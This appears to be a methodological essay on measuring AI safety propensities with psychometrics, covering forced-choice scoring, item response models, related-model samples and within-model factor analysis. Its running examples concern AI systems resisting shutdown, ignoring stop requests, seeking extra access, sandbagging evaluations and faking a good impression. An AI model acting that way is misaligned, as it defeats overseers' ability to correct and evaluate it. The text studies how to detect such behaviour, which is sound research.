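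Some tests make a system choose between two motives. Suppose evaluators write 30 items about three motives: staying in operation, finishing the task and pleasing the user. Ten items cover each pair of motives, and the evaluators count how often a system chooses each motive. The three counts always add up to 30, so a system that chooses one motive more often must choose another less often. Psychometricians call such scores ipsative.

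The constant total makes the correlations negative. If k scores have equal variances v and equal correlations r, the variance of their sum is kv + k(k − 1)rv. Because the sum is constant, this variance is zero, so r must be −1/(k − 1). With three motives r is −0.5, and with five it is −0.25, whether the motives themselves are unrelated or strongly correlated.

A general factor disappears completely. Suppose each motive's strength is g, a general drive, plus something specific to that motive. When a system compares two motives, g cancels out:

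(g + s₁) − (g + s₂) = s₁ − s₂

A system with all three motives strong makes the same choices as one with all three weak if the differences between the motives are the same. Negative correlations in forced-choice data are therefore not evidence against a common source.

Thurstonian item response models can recover the strengths. They take their name from Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 described a comparison as the difference between two latent values. Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a version for forced-choice questionnaires in 2011. In logistic form, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

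P = σ(a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ − b)

If a₁ and a₂ are equal, raising both traits by the same amount does not change the predicted choice, so the general level still cannot be recovered. The model can recover it only when the discriminations differ, and does so best when some have opposite signs.

Suppose one system has θ₁ = 2 for staying in operation and θ₂ = 2 for finishing tasks, and another has 0 for both. Given a choice between "I try to stay in operation" and "I finish my tasks", with discriminations of 1 and b = 0, both systems choose each statement half the time. If the second statement is instead "I leave tasks unfinished", its discrimination is −1, and the choice depends on θ₁ + θ₂ rather than θ₁ − θ₂. The first system then chooses the statement about staying in operation 98 percent of the time, and the second still does so 50 percent of the time.

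In such pairs, a system that wants to make a good impression may avoid "I leave tasks unfinished" whatever its other motives, because the statement sounds bad. A useful questionnaire must therefore pair statements that differ in direction but sound equally good. It also needs enough test-takers to estimate a discrimination for every statement.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, show how to build pairs of personality statements that sound about equally desirable. They had two language models rate the desirability of 98 statements on a nine-point scale. An optimization procedure then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits, balancing positive and negative statements. The two statements in each pair differed by at most 0.18 points in desirability.

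Nine language models, each imitating 50 invented personas, answered the questionnaire under instructions to be honest or to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression shifted the scores considerably. The matched pairs reduced this shift substantially and still recovered most of the information about the personas. Because the models were told to imitate known personality profiles, the study shows that the method can recover a profile assigned by a prompt, not that a model has a stable trait of its own.

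### A latent trait or a rate of behavior

Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should try to measure θ or only how often a behavior occurs. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures frequency. It defines a model's propensity as the share of scenarios in which the model uses a misaligned tool at any point as pressure on it increases, averaged across domains. This number is easy to understand and requires no statistical model of the test-taker.

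However, a rate depends on which situations evaluators include. A system with θ = 0 postpones shutdown in 18 percent of trials on the item above. If half the trials instead used a more difficult item, with b = 3, the same system's rate would fall to 10 percent. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make this objection to existing propensity scores. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that propensities are dispositions, which concern what a system would do under various conditions, and that evaluators conflate them with observed performance.

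The first objection to θ is that its scale has no natural zero or unit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers must fix both by convention, and that θ doesn't automatically mean the same thing in different groups of test-takers. *Artificiality's First Exam* reports a more radical criticism, that any transformation of θ that preserves the order of the test-takers gives an equally valid model. Spagliardi and colleagues found that models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark could differ by nearly five units of θ. On 1,000 prompts, those scores differ by about 42 responses. The logistic curve stretches small differences near 100 percent, so a five-unit gap in that range may make little practical difference.

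When one trait explains the answers, ranking models by θ gives nearly the same order as ranking them by raw score. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher on all six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analyzed. Unlike raw scores, item response models also predict which items a system should pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used these predictions to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behavior during an evaluation. They prompted models to be extremely cautious on selected items, and their test flagged 90 to 97 percent of these runs, compared with 10 percent of ordinary runs. When the models were cautious on every item, the test flagged only 35 percent, because the answers then looked like those of a model that is simply more cautious.

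Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither an average score nor a latent ability is the correct target in itself, since they measure different things. In their experiments, a Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. They also respond to the view that evaluations should above all predict what happens in deployment, arguing that a model of the underlying trait can complement such predictions by clarifying what is being predicted.

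An evaluator who wants to predict behavior in deployment needs θ and the parameters of the new situation. For a situation with a = 1.5 and b = 4, the two-parameter model predicts that a system at θ = 0 would postpone a shutdown in 0.2 percent of cases and a system at θ = 2 in 5 percent. But b = 4 is an assumption until someone observes systems in that situation or finds a reliable way to estimate its difficulty from a description. The prediction also assumes that the same θ applies there.

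## Too few models, too closely related

Factor models and item response models both assume a large sample of unrelated test-takers. Psychologists can often recruit hundreds of people, few of whom are related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their study of 192 models as the largest psychometric analysis of AI safety tests so far, but many of those models were built from the same base weights or by the same developer.

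### Fewer systems than tests

Petrova and Burden had scores for 24 models on 37 behaviors. Once the scores are standardized, 24 models can differ in at most 23 independent ways, so at least 14 of the correlation matrix's 37 eigenvalues are exactly zero, whatever the models are like. That matrix can't be inverted, which rules out the usual checks of whether data suit factor analysis. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this and warn that their factor structure may not be stable.

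Chance also has a large effect on individual correlations. If the 37 behaviors had nothing in common, about 33 of the 666 correlations would still be stronger than 0.40 in one direction or the other. Loadings are just as uncertain unless they are very high. If we treat each loading as an ordinary correlation across 24 models, the 95 percent confidence intervals are:

| Loading | Interval |
|---|---|
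| 0.963 (strategic deception) | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| 0.60 (a moderate loading) | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| 0.232 (sandbagging) | −0.19 to 0.58 |

The number of test-takers a factor analysis needs depends on the data. In 1999, Robert MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples from populations whose factors they knew and checked how well factor analysis recovered those factors. The ratio of test-takers to tests, which many rules of thumb rely on, predicted recovery poorly. Recovery depended more on the number of tests per factor and on the communalities, the share of each test's variance that the factors explain. When every communality was above about 60 percent, samples well below 100 could be enough. With low communalities and only three or four tests per factor, researchers needed several hundred test-takers. Joost de Winter, Dimitra Dodou and Peter Wieringa reported in 2009 that even samples well below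 50 can be enough if loadings are high, factors are few and tests are many.

Petrova and Burden's general factor is close to this favorable case because the first component explains about 60 percent of the variance and 37 behaviors help estimate it. Their 24 models probably give a fair estimate of that component. But the simulated test-takers were independent of one another, so the simulations are too optimistic for related AI systems.

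### Items that separate one half of the models

Item response models need even more data because they estimate a discrimination for every prompt. In a small sample, every model above a certain θ may refuse a prompt and every model below it may comply, possibly just by chance. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much this matters by randomly splitting their models into two halves and fitting the two-parameter model to each. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the prompts kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench.

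They then added priors, assumptions about which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Priors pull extreme estimates back toward ordinary values, and with them the top prompts kept 68 and 76 percent. That is still a considerable loss for prompts an evaluator might use to build a shorter test.

A random split also can't detect a problem that exists in both halves. Of the 192 models, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and a random split puts about half of them on each side. If Qwen models tend to refuse in words that a string-matching judge doesn't recognize, a prompt could have high discrimination in both halves because it separates Qwen from the other models. Keeping all of a developer's models in the same half would be a harder test.

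### Two lineages that look like one factor

Suppose 12 of the 24 systems that take the example battery descend from one base model and 12 from another. On every test, the first group shows the worrying behavior in 20 percent of trials on average and the second in 30 percent. The standard deviation within each group is 5 points, so the group means are d = 2 standard deviations apart. Within each group, the tests are uncorrelated.

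Across all 24 systems, the tests nevertheless correlate:

1. Measured in within-group standard deviations, one group's average is d/2 below the overall average and the other's is d/2 above it.
2. The difference between groups therefore adds (d/2)² = 0.25d² to the variance of each test, which is 1 within groups.
3. It adds the same amount to the covariance of any two tests, because the second group scores higher on both.
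4. The correlation is r = 0.25d² / (1 + 0.25d²).

With d = 2, every correlation is 0.5. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.2, and a gap of three gives 0.69.

One factor fits these data perfectly. Even if the gap differs from test to test, the correlation between two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test, so every tetrad is zero. With d = 2 on all nine tests, each loading is 0.71, and Cronbach's alpha and omega-hierarchical are both 0.90. More lineages can produce more factors, up to one fewer than the number of lineages.

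Such a factor could still reflect a goal, if one developer's training instilled it and the other's didn't. But the evidence would be a single comparison between two lineages. Anything else that differs between them, such as bluntness or the amount of safety training, would explain the correlations equally well.

Petrova and Burden's data contain a gap of nearly this size. Half of their models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which mostly keep their weights private, and the other half come from five developers that mostly release their weights. The first half averages 4.05 on the five-point scale and the second averages 3.41, a difference of about 1.8 within-group standard deviations. By the formula above, this gap accounts for about 45 percent of the variance in overall scores.

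The variance of an overall score comes almost entirely from the correlations among the behaviors, so the gap probably also accounts for about 45 percent of the mean correlation, or 0.24 out of 0.54. Among models in the same half, the mean correlation would then be about (0.54 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.39. Petrova and Burden suggest that the gap exists because the large laboratories invest more in alignment training, in which case much of their general factor measures who built a model.

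### The effective number of systems

Models from the same developer also have similar published overall scores. The three Mistral models score between 2.92 and 3.16, and the three Anthropic models between 4.33 and 4.66. Across all nine developers, the correlation between two models from the same developer is about 0.78. Scores for individual behaviors are noisier than the overall score, so suppose the correlation for a single behavior is 0.7.

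The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth. For n observations that all correlate at ρ (rho), the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. If the 36 Qwen models correlated at 0.7, they would be worth 1.4 independent systems, and adding more Qwen models would hardly change that.

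For several developers, the formula becomes N² / (N + ρS), where S is the sum of n(n − 1) over developers. Petrova and Burden tested three or four models from each of six developers and one from each of the other three, so S is 54. Their 24 models therefore give an estimate of the average score as precise as one from 576 / (24 + 0.7 × 54) = 9.3 independent models.

Factor analysis depends on correlations between tests rather than on averages. If two tests are unrelated, the products of their scores correlate at 0.7² = 0.49 between models from the same developer, so the 24 models are equivalent to 576 / (24 + 0.49 × 54) = 11.4 independent ones. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.40 for 24. The median correlation in Petrova and Burden's data is 0.598, so about half of their correlations would no longer be individually significant.

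The effective number thus depends on what researchers are estimating. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) show this for panels of language models that label text. Across three tasks, the same 32 judges were equivalent to about 2 independent votes by one measure of their errors, 2.3 to 3.8 by how closely they matched the distribution of human answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 by the diversity of their errors.

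### Similarity between developers

Even the nine developers may not be nine independent groups. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that across 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, a shared developer and a shared architecture each raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

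Studies of AI judges found the same kind of overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those correlations are partly due to events that surprised every forecaster, which would make even unrelated models err in the same direction.

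All four studies measure how similar models' errors are, not whether the models score alike on a battery of safety tests. Similarity also matters less for factor analysis than for voting. If all 24 systems resembled one another equally, their common part would disappear when researchers subtracted each test's average, and the correlations between tests would be unaffected. Uneven similarity creates false factors, so the stronger agreement within families and among accurate models is more of a concern than the high average agreement. Even if the similarity were uniform, a factor found among systems built in much the same way might not exist in systems built differently.

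### Modeling and resampling families

A multilevel factor model splits each score into an average for the model's developer and a deviation from that average, then fits factors to each part separately. In the example with two lineages, it would show a perfect factor between lineages and none within them.

A multilevel model requires the AI systems to be grouped correctly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) puts a base model and its fine-tuned version in different families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. For safety behavior, this choice could determine whether a factor appears between families or within them. The usual multilevel model also assumes that the groups are independent draws from a wider population and that the factors within each group are the same. It also needs many groups. In simulations published in 2001, Joop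 Hox and Cora Maas often got impossible estimates for the between-group part of the model even with 50 groups, and there are only nine developers here.

Analyzing only how models deviate from their developer's average doesn't require many developers. But it discards the three developers with only one model each, and it can't detect a goal that one developer's models all have to the same degree.

Resampling by family is simpler. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models from 23 families text versions of 13 psychological tasks. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, and they repeated their factor analysis on 2,000 such samples. They also tested whether they could predict a left-out family's scores from the results of the other families. Grouping the tasks as psychologists do, for example into working memory and social reasoning,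 didn't reliably predict those scores better than grouping them at random.

Resampling lineages shows how uncertain a factor is, but it doesn't remove the effect of descent. In the two-lineage example, each resample draws two lineages with replacement. Half of the resamples include both lineages and give correlations near 0.5, while the rest include the same lineage twice and give correlations near 0. An evaluator would see from this split that the factor depends on the comparison between lineages. With nine developers, that dependence is harder to see, and intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow. The method also assumes that the families are independent of one another.

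### Removing near-duplicates

Evaluators can instead drop nearly identical models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so the filter removed near-copies but left many closely related models.

Filtering by behavior doesn't rely on developers' accounts of where their models come from. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalog entries that disagreed with each other on 8 to 9 percent of items, while each disagreed with itself on about 10 percent when they repeated the test, so the two probably run the same weights. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement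 linking the two. The statistical tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) indicate that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, was not trained independently of Meta's Llama 2.

The filter can fail because it assumes that models with similar answers are related. Accurate models tend to agree, so a strict threshold would remove capable models that different companies built separately. If one goal made unrelated systems behave alike, filtering on safety behavior would also discard some of the evidence for that goal. Evaluators should therefore use questions unrelated to the battery to find duplicates.

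### Methods from evolutionary biology

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein illustrated it with 40 imaginary species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits seem to correlate across all 40 species, but the correlation vanishes within each group.

His solution, independent contrasts, starts with two sister species and subtracts one's value from the other's on each trait. These differences reflect only changes since the two species split, so they are independent of what happened elsewhere in the tree. The method then divides each difference by the square root of the total branch length between the two species, because longer separation allows more change. It replaces the pair with a weighted average of their values and repeats the procedure up the tree. For 24 systems, this gives 23 independent contrasts, and the method calculates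 the correlation between two traits from them.

In the example with two lineages, 22 contrasts compare systems within a lineage and show no correlation. One compares the lineages. Its influence depends on the branch lengths in the tree:

| Assumed history of the two base models | Size of the contrast between lineages | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Long separate histories, which make a gap of d = 2 unsurprising | 1 | 1 / (22 + 1) = 0.04 |
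| No separate histories | 4.9 | 24 / (22 + 24) = 0.52 |

The second row is the uncorrected correlation. The method therefore needs a correct tree with correct branch lengths, and it assumes that traits drift at random, at a rate proportional to branch length.

Language models satisfy these assumptions poorly, although researchers can reconstruct family trees for them. *PhyloLM* (2024) treats the words a model generates in a given context much as geneticists treat the variants of a gene. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree from differences in how models function, and the tree generally recovers known lines of descent, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. But using a tree inferred from behavior to correct comparisons of behavior for shared descent is partly circular, since unrelated models that have come to act alike would look like relatives. Developers also merge models, so one model can have several parents.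 *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face, points out that such histories do not form a tree. Branch lengths are also hard to assign, because a short round of safety training may change behavior more than a much longer period of other training.

Separately trained base models also have no common ancestor. Linguists face the same problem with unrelated language families. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), phylogenetic methods don't work across several families, and treating each family as a group in a multilevel model is only a partial substitute because it ignores the structure within each family.

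Knowing which models descend from which can improve predictions even without a full evolutionary model. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted the benchmark results of up to 2,934 models with a latent-variable model that penalizes large differences between the estimated positions of parent and child models. The penalty raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. It wouldn't correct the loadings in a safety battery, because the software would still count every related model as a full observation when estimating those loadings.

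## Differences between models and variation within one

Suppose evaluators tested 500 unrelated models, varied the formats and judges, and still found a strong general factor. The factor would describe how the models differ from one another, but it might not correspond to anything inside a single model. Psychologists have long debated the same problem with factors found across people.

### What a difference between people can explain

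Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, accept that differences in intelligence between groups of people cause differences in their average scores. But they argue that a standard factor model can't support the claim that one person's intelligence causes that person's answers, because it gives each person a single fixed value on the latent variable. A cause has to vary along with its effect, so in their words "a constant cannot be a cause". In their view, people confuse the two claims when they say that Einstein solved hard problems because he was extraordinarily intelligent.

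They illustrate this by imagining Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. This account includes perception and memory but not intelligence. Similarly, the log of an agent that ignored a stop request might show that it read the request, noticed two unfinished tests and ran them, but its score on a general factor would not be one of those steps.

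Height is different because a change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference between two people. If Einstein wore platform shoes, he could reach the same shelf as a taller person. The hypothesis about the example battery requires the goal to work like height, which comparing systems doesn't test. Strengthening the goal in one system would have to make that system behave like another whose goal was already stronger.

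The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. Replying in *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited the argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent-variable models. An evaluator needs evidence about single systems either way, because calling the factor a cause is already a claim about each system if Weinberger is right, and the factor implies nothing about any of them if he is wrong.

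### The two conditions of ergodicity

Peter Molenaar stated the problem mathematically in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). He restated it in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015) using Raymond Cattell's "data box", a cube whose three axes are persons, variables and occasions. Most factor analyses use a slice with many persons on one occasion. A researcher can instead take one person on many occasions and factor-analyze how that person's scores vary over time.

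The two slices give the same results only if the process is ergodic, which for normally distributed data requires two conditions:

1. The process is stable over time. Its averages stay constant, and it has no trends or cycles.
2. The same model holds for every individual, with the same number of factors, the same loadings and the same error variances.

If either condition fails, Molenaar concludes, no general law connects the structure across people to the structure within any of them. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and two collaborators gave some individuals a one-factor structure, others a two-factor structure, and so on. A model with only one or two factors was an excellent fit to the population, although most individuals had a different structure.

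A language model with fixed weights easily meets the first condition if every test starts in a fresh session. The second is much harder to meet because it also requires every individual to have the same average over time, as Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) point out in *Ergodicity in psychology*. Models that resist shutdown at different long-run rates violate it, and a factor like Petrova and Burden's consists of such differences. The loadings may still be similar between models and within one, but an evaluator has to check.

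Comparisons between individuals can still be useful when the conditions fail. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, note that scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. They recommend stating a theory precisely enough to derive what it predicts at each level. For example, a theory might hold that each system has a goal to keep operating and acts on it more when a situation threatens its operation. The theory would predict correlations across systems if the goal's strength varies, and correlations across situations within one system if the threat varies. Finding the correlations across systems but not those within one system would count against the theory.

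### Positive across models, negative within each

Suppose four models seek extra access (x₆) and resist shutdown (x₃) in four contexts. Each cell gives the percentage of trials with access seeking, then the percentage with shutdown resistance:

| Model | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 26 | 8 / 18 | 12 / 22 | 16 / 14 | 10 / 20 |
| B | 14 / 16 | 18 / 8 | 22 / 12 | 26 / 4 | 20 / 10 |
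| C | 24 / 46 | 28 / 38 | 32 / 42 | 36 / 34 | 30 / 40 |
| D | 34 / 36 | 38 / 28 | 42 / 32 | 46 / 24 | 40 / 30 |

Across the four model averages, the deviations from the mean are −15, −5, 5 and 15 for access and −5, −15, 15 and 5 for resistance. Their products add up to 300, and the squared deviations add up to 500 for each behavior, so the correlation is 300/500 = 0.60. Within each model, the deviations across contexts are −6, −2, 2 and 6 for access and 6, −2, 2 and −6 for resistance. Their products add up to −64 and the squares to 80 for each behavior, so the correlation is −0.80 in every model. Treating all 16 cells as separate observations gives a correlation of 0.41, which describes neither the relationship between models nor the relationship within one.

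Obtaining wide permissions and continuing to work after a stop request could easily be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated within one. Developers who reward persistence more strongly may produce models that do more of both. But within one model, an agent that obtains wide permissions may finish sooner and have nothing left to do when the stop request arrives.

The positive correlation across models is useful for choosing between them, since a model that seeks less access also tends to resist shutdown less. It would mislead an overseer monitoring one deployed model, because that model tends to resist shutdown less in sessions where it seeks more access. This negative correlation doesn't rule out that one goal explains both behaviors, because an agent with extra access may have less need to resist.

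### Sycophancy at the two levels

Research on sycophancy may contain a real example. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked ten models to prove false mathematical statements. Models that were better at mathematics tended to produce fewer such "proofs", with a correlation of −0.62 between utility and sycophancy. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead compared six languages within each model and measured how often the model abandoned an answer it had originally got right. This rate correlated positively and consistently with accuracy, so models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages in which they were more accurate.

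The contrast is only suggestive. The two studies used different tests, and the correlation across ten models has a wide confidence interval (about −0.90 to 0.02). Six languages is also a small sample, and only some of the positive correlations were significant.

Researchers sometimes use differences between models to infer how a single model works, without testing that inference. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sycophancy toward a single user correlated with conformity to a group of other agents across 15 models (R² = 0.31, or r = 0.56). It concludes that a "shared susceptibility factor" governs a model's response. But the correlation shows only that models scoring high on one tend to score high on the other. Different amounts of training against agreeableness could produce that pattern even if each model handled the two kinds of pressure through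 separate mechanisms.

Evidence from inside models can instead suggest separate mechanisms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) added directions to models' internal activations and could alter sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement independently of one another. The 15-model study covered different behaviors, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why giving behaviors a single label is not evidence that they share a mechanism.

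### A goal that every system shares

A factor analysis can also fail to detect a goal that every system has. Everyone needs oxygen, which explains why swimmers surface and why people leave smoke-filled rooms. A factor analysis of people would not detect this need, because people hardly differ in it.

Take two tests that each load 0.6 on the goal to keep operating when its strength has a standard deviation of 1 across systems. The goal then contributes 0.36 to each test's variance, and everything else contributes 0.64. If the standard deviation is s instead, the correlation between the tests is

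r = 0.36s² / (0.36s² + 0.64)

| Standard deviation of the goal's strength | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 |

The formula does not include the goal's average strength. If every system pursued the goal intensely but equally, the correlation would still be zero. Standardizing the scores subtracts each test's average, which would remove the effect of a goal that all the systems share equally.

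A thousand copies of one model have the same goal, if they have any, so a factor analysis across them finds only sampling noise. Models from different developers could come close to this case if similar training gave them all the same goal. A weak general factor is therefore poor evidence that models have no goal.

Observing one model on many occasions doesn't necessarily show whether one goal explains its results. Borsboom and colleagues call a trait "locally irrelevant" if it produces differences between people but is so stable that it explains no variation within them. A constant goal is locally irrelevant unless the situations vary in how much they bear on it. A within-model analysis must therefore include contexts that threaten the model's operation and contexts that do not.

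### How far apart the levels are in people

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the gap in six samples of people with many repeated measurements each. In one sample, 78 people rated their mood and behavior four times a day for 30 days. The researchers calculated each correlation within every person over time, then across people on many separate occasions. Here are six of their nine comparisons:

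| Pair of measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation between persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and a breathing-related measure of its variability | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Positive and negative mood (depression trial) | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
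| Low-arousal positive and negative mood | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |

Fisher and colleagues found that the averages at the two levels agreed in four of the nine comparisons. The correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much between persons as between occasions, and 2.84 times as much on average.

That ratio exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because each cross-section contains largely the same people, which keeps its correlations similar. It is better to compare the variation between people with the variation expected by chance. After the researchers removed the dependence of each rating on earlier ones, the within-person correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across people. With about 130 ratings per person, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07, accounting for roughly a tenth of the observed variance.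 Most of the variation therefore reflects real differences between people.

Variation within one model can also have a different structure from differences between models. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that between-person analyses apply to individuals only under strict conditions. A later review, *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, cites Molenaar and Campbell's factor analyses of individual people's repeated answers to a personality questionnaire as evidence that these conditions often aren't met.

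These numbers show that a correlation can be about half as strong within individuals as across them, even for symptoms that clinicians consider closely related. The numbers themselves don't apply to language models, which don't have moods that drift over a month.

### Factor analysis over contexts

A within-model analysis of the example battery would treat contexts as the test-takers:

1. Choose one model and write, say, 200 contexts that differ in the task, the organization and how much they threaten the model's operation.
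2. Adapt all nine tests to each context and run each one many times in fresh sessions.
3. Put the rates in a table with 200 rows and nine columns, and standardize each column.
4. Factor-analyze the correlations between columns.
5. Repeat this for other models and compare the loadings.

The score on test i in context c is then

xᵢ꜀ = λᵢη꜀ + εᵢ꜀

where η꜀ is how strongly context c brings out whatever the tests have in common. If that is a goal to keep operating, η꜀ should be high in the threatening contexts.

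With few runs per context, sampling noise makes correlations between tests look weaker than they are. If a behavior occurs in about 20 percent of trials, a rate estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the true rates vary across contexts with a standard deviation of 10 points, 76 percent of the observed variance comes from true differences between contexts, and a true correlation of 0.5 between two tests would appear as 0.38. With only ten runs per context, it would appear as 0.19. Running each of nine tests 50 times in 200 contexts takes 90,000 runs per model.

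Researchers compare loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ = Σλᵢμᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμᵢ²), where λ and μ are the two sets of loadings. By convention, a value of at least 0.85 indicates the same factor. Suppose that across models, two shutdown tests load 0.7 and 0.9 and two access tests load 0.6 and 0.8. If the loadings within one model are the same size but the access loadings are negative, φ is 0.30 / 2.30 = 0.13.

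Differences between contexts can create false factors, just as differences between lineages can. If half of the contexts are longer or more dramatic, and the model misbehaves more in those contexts on every test, the test scores will correlate even without a shared goal. An evaluator should therefore vary the threat to the model independently of length, tone and difficulty.

### What to vary

| What varies | What a factor analysis can show | Main complication |
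|---|---|---|
| Prompts or contexts | Which behaviors rise and fall together as the situation changes | Groups of similar contexts create factors |
| System prompts | Which behaviors change together when someone instructs the model to act differently | The model may imitate popular ideas about which traits go together |
| Sampled runs of one prompt | Whether chance differences early in a session make several behaviors more likely later | Separate runs are independent, so their scores can't correlate |
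| Training checkpoints | Which behaviors develop together | Behaviors that rise steadily correlate whatever their causes |

Context is the best thing to vary within one model when testing the goal hypothesis, since a goal should matter more in some situations than in others. Varying the system prompt mostly shows what a model can be told to be. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had several language models answer a survey about learning habits and factor-analyzed each model's answers separately. The factor structures differed between models, and in Claude's answers three of the survey's scales merged into one factor. But the factors describe the learners a model simulates, so they don't show how the model itself behaves.

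Trends complicate comparisons between checkpoints of one model. Suppose access seeking rises over five checkpoints from 5 to 9, 12, 17 and 20 percent, and shutdown resistance rises from 3 to 6, 11, 13 and 18 percent. The two correlate at 0.98, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at −0.99, so the correlation between the levels mostly reflects a shared trend. The trend violates the first condition of ergodicity. Comparing fine-tuned copies of one model raises other issues, because the researcher has caused the differences between them.

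### Copying and resetting a model

Psychometricians have long defined a person's probability of giving an answer by a thought experiment in which the person takes the same test repeatedly and is brainwashed in between. Borsboom and colleagues point out that, because nobody can erase a person's memory this way, we can't test the important assumption that a success rate across people also applies to each of them. If 70 percent of people at John's level of intelligence answer an item correctly, John himself might succeed 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of those people might always succeed while the rest always fail.

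Evaluators can test a language model repeatedly, starting a new session each time. If it postpones shutdown in 70 of 100 sessions, they can run the same test on 20 other models with similar factor scores to see whether those models postpone it about as often.

Evaluators can also save a session at turn 20, make nine copies and give each a different test. This keeps the tests from affecting one another, whereas a person who has just taken an honesty test may answer the next test differently because of it. The nine scores still share everything that happened up to turn 20. If an evaluator repeats this for 200 sampled sessions that begin with the same prompt, correlations between the test scores across sessions would show whether some sessions put the model in a state that affects several behaviors.

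These methods need fixed weights and control over what the model remembers. An evaluator who uses a company's hosted model may not notice an update between two batches of tests, and a saved memory of earlier conversations would undo the reset.

### What studies have done so far

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have factor-analyzed several safety behaviors across many contexts within one model. Most work compares different models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) finds factors such as how much an agent plans, and treats them as traits that a model can have more or less of. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports one dominant dimension across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and describes it as one along which models differ.

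In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras compared a factor analysis of all individual runs with one of each model's average answers. The five factors matched across the two analyses with congruence of at least 0.990, and he concluded that they reflect differences between models. The match can't show what structure, if any, exists within a model.

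*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) used single responses as its unit of analysis. It coded 6,275 open-ended responses for ten themes, such as punishment or shame and evaluation pressure, and kept three factors. The themes describe what models wrote about themselves rather than what they did in behavioral tests.

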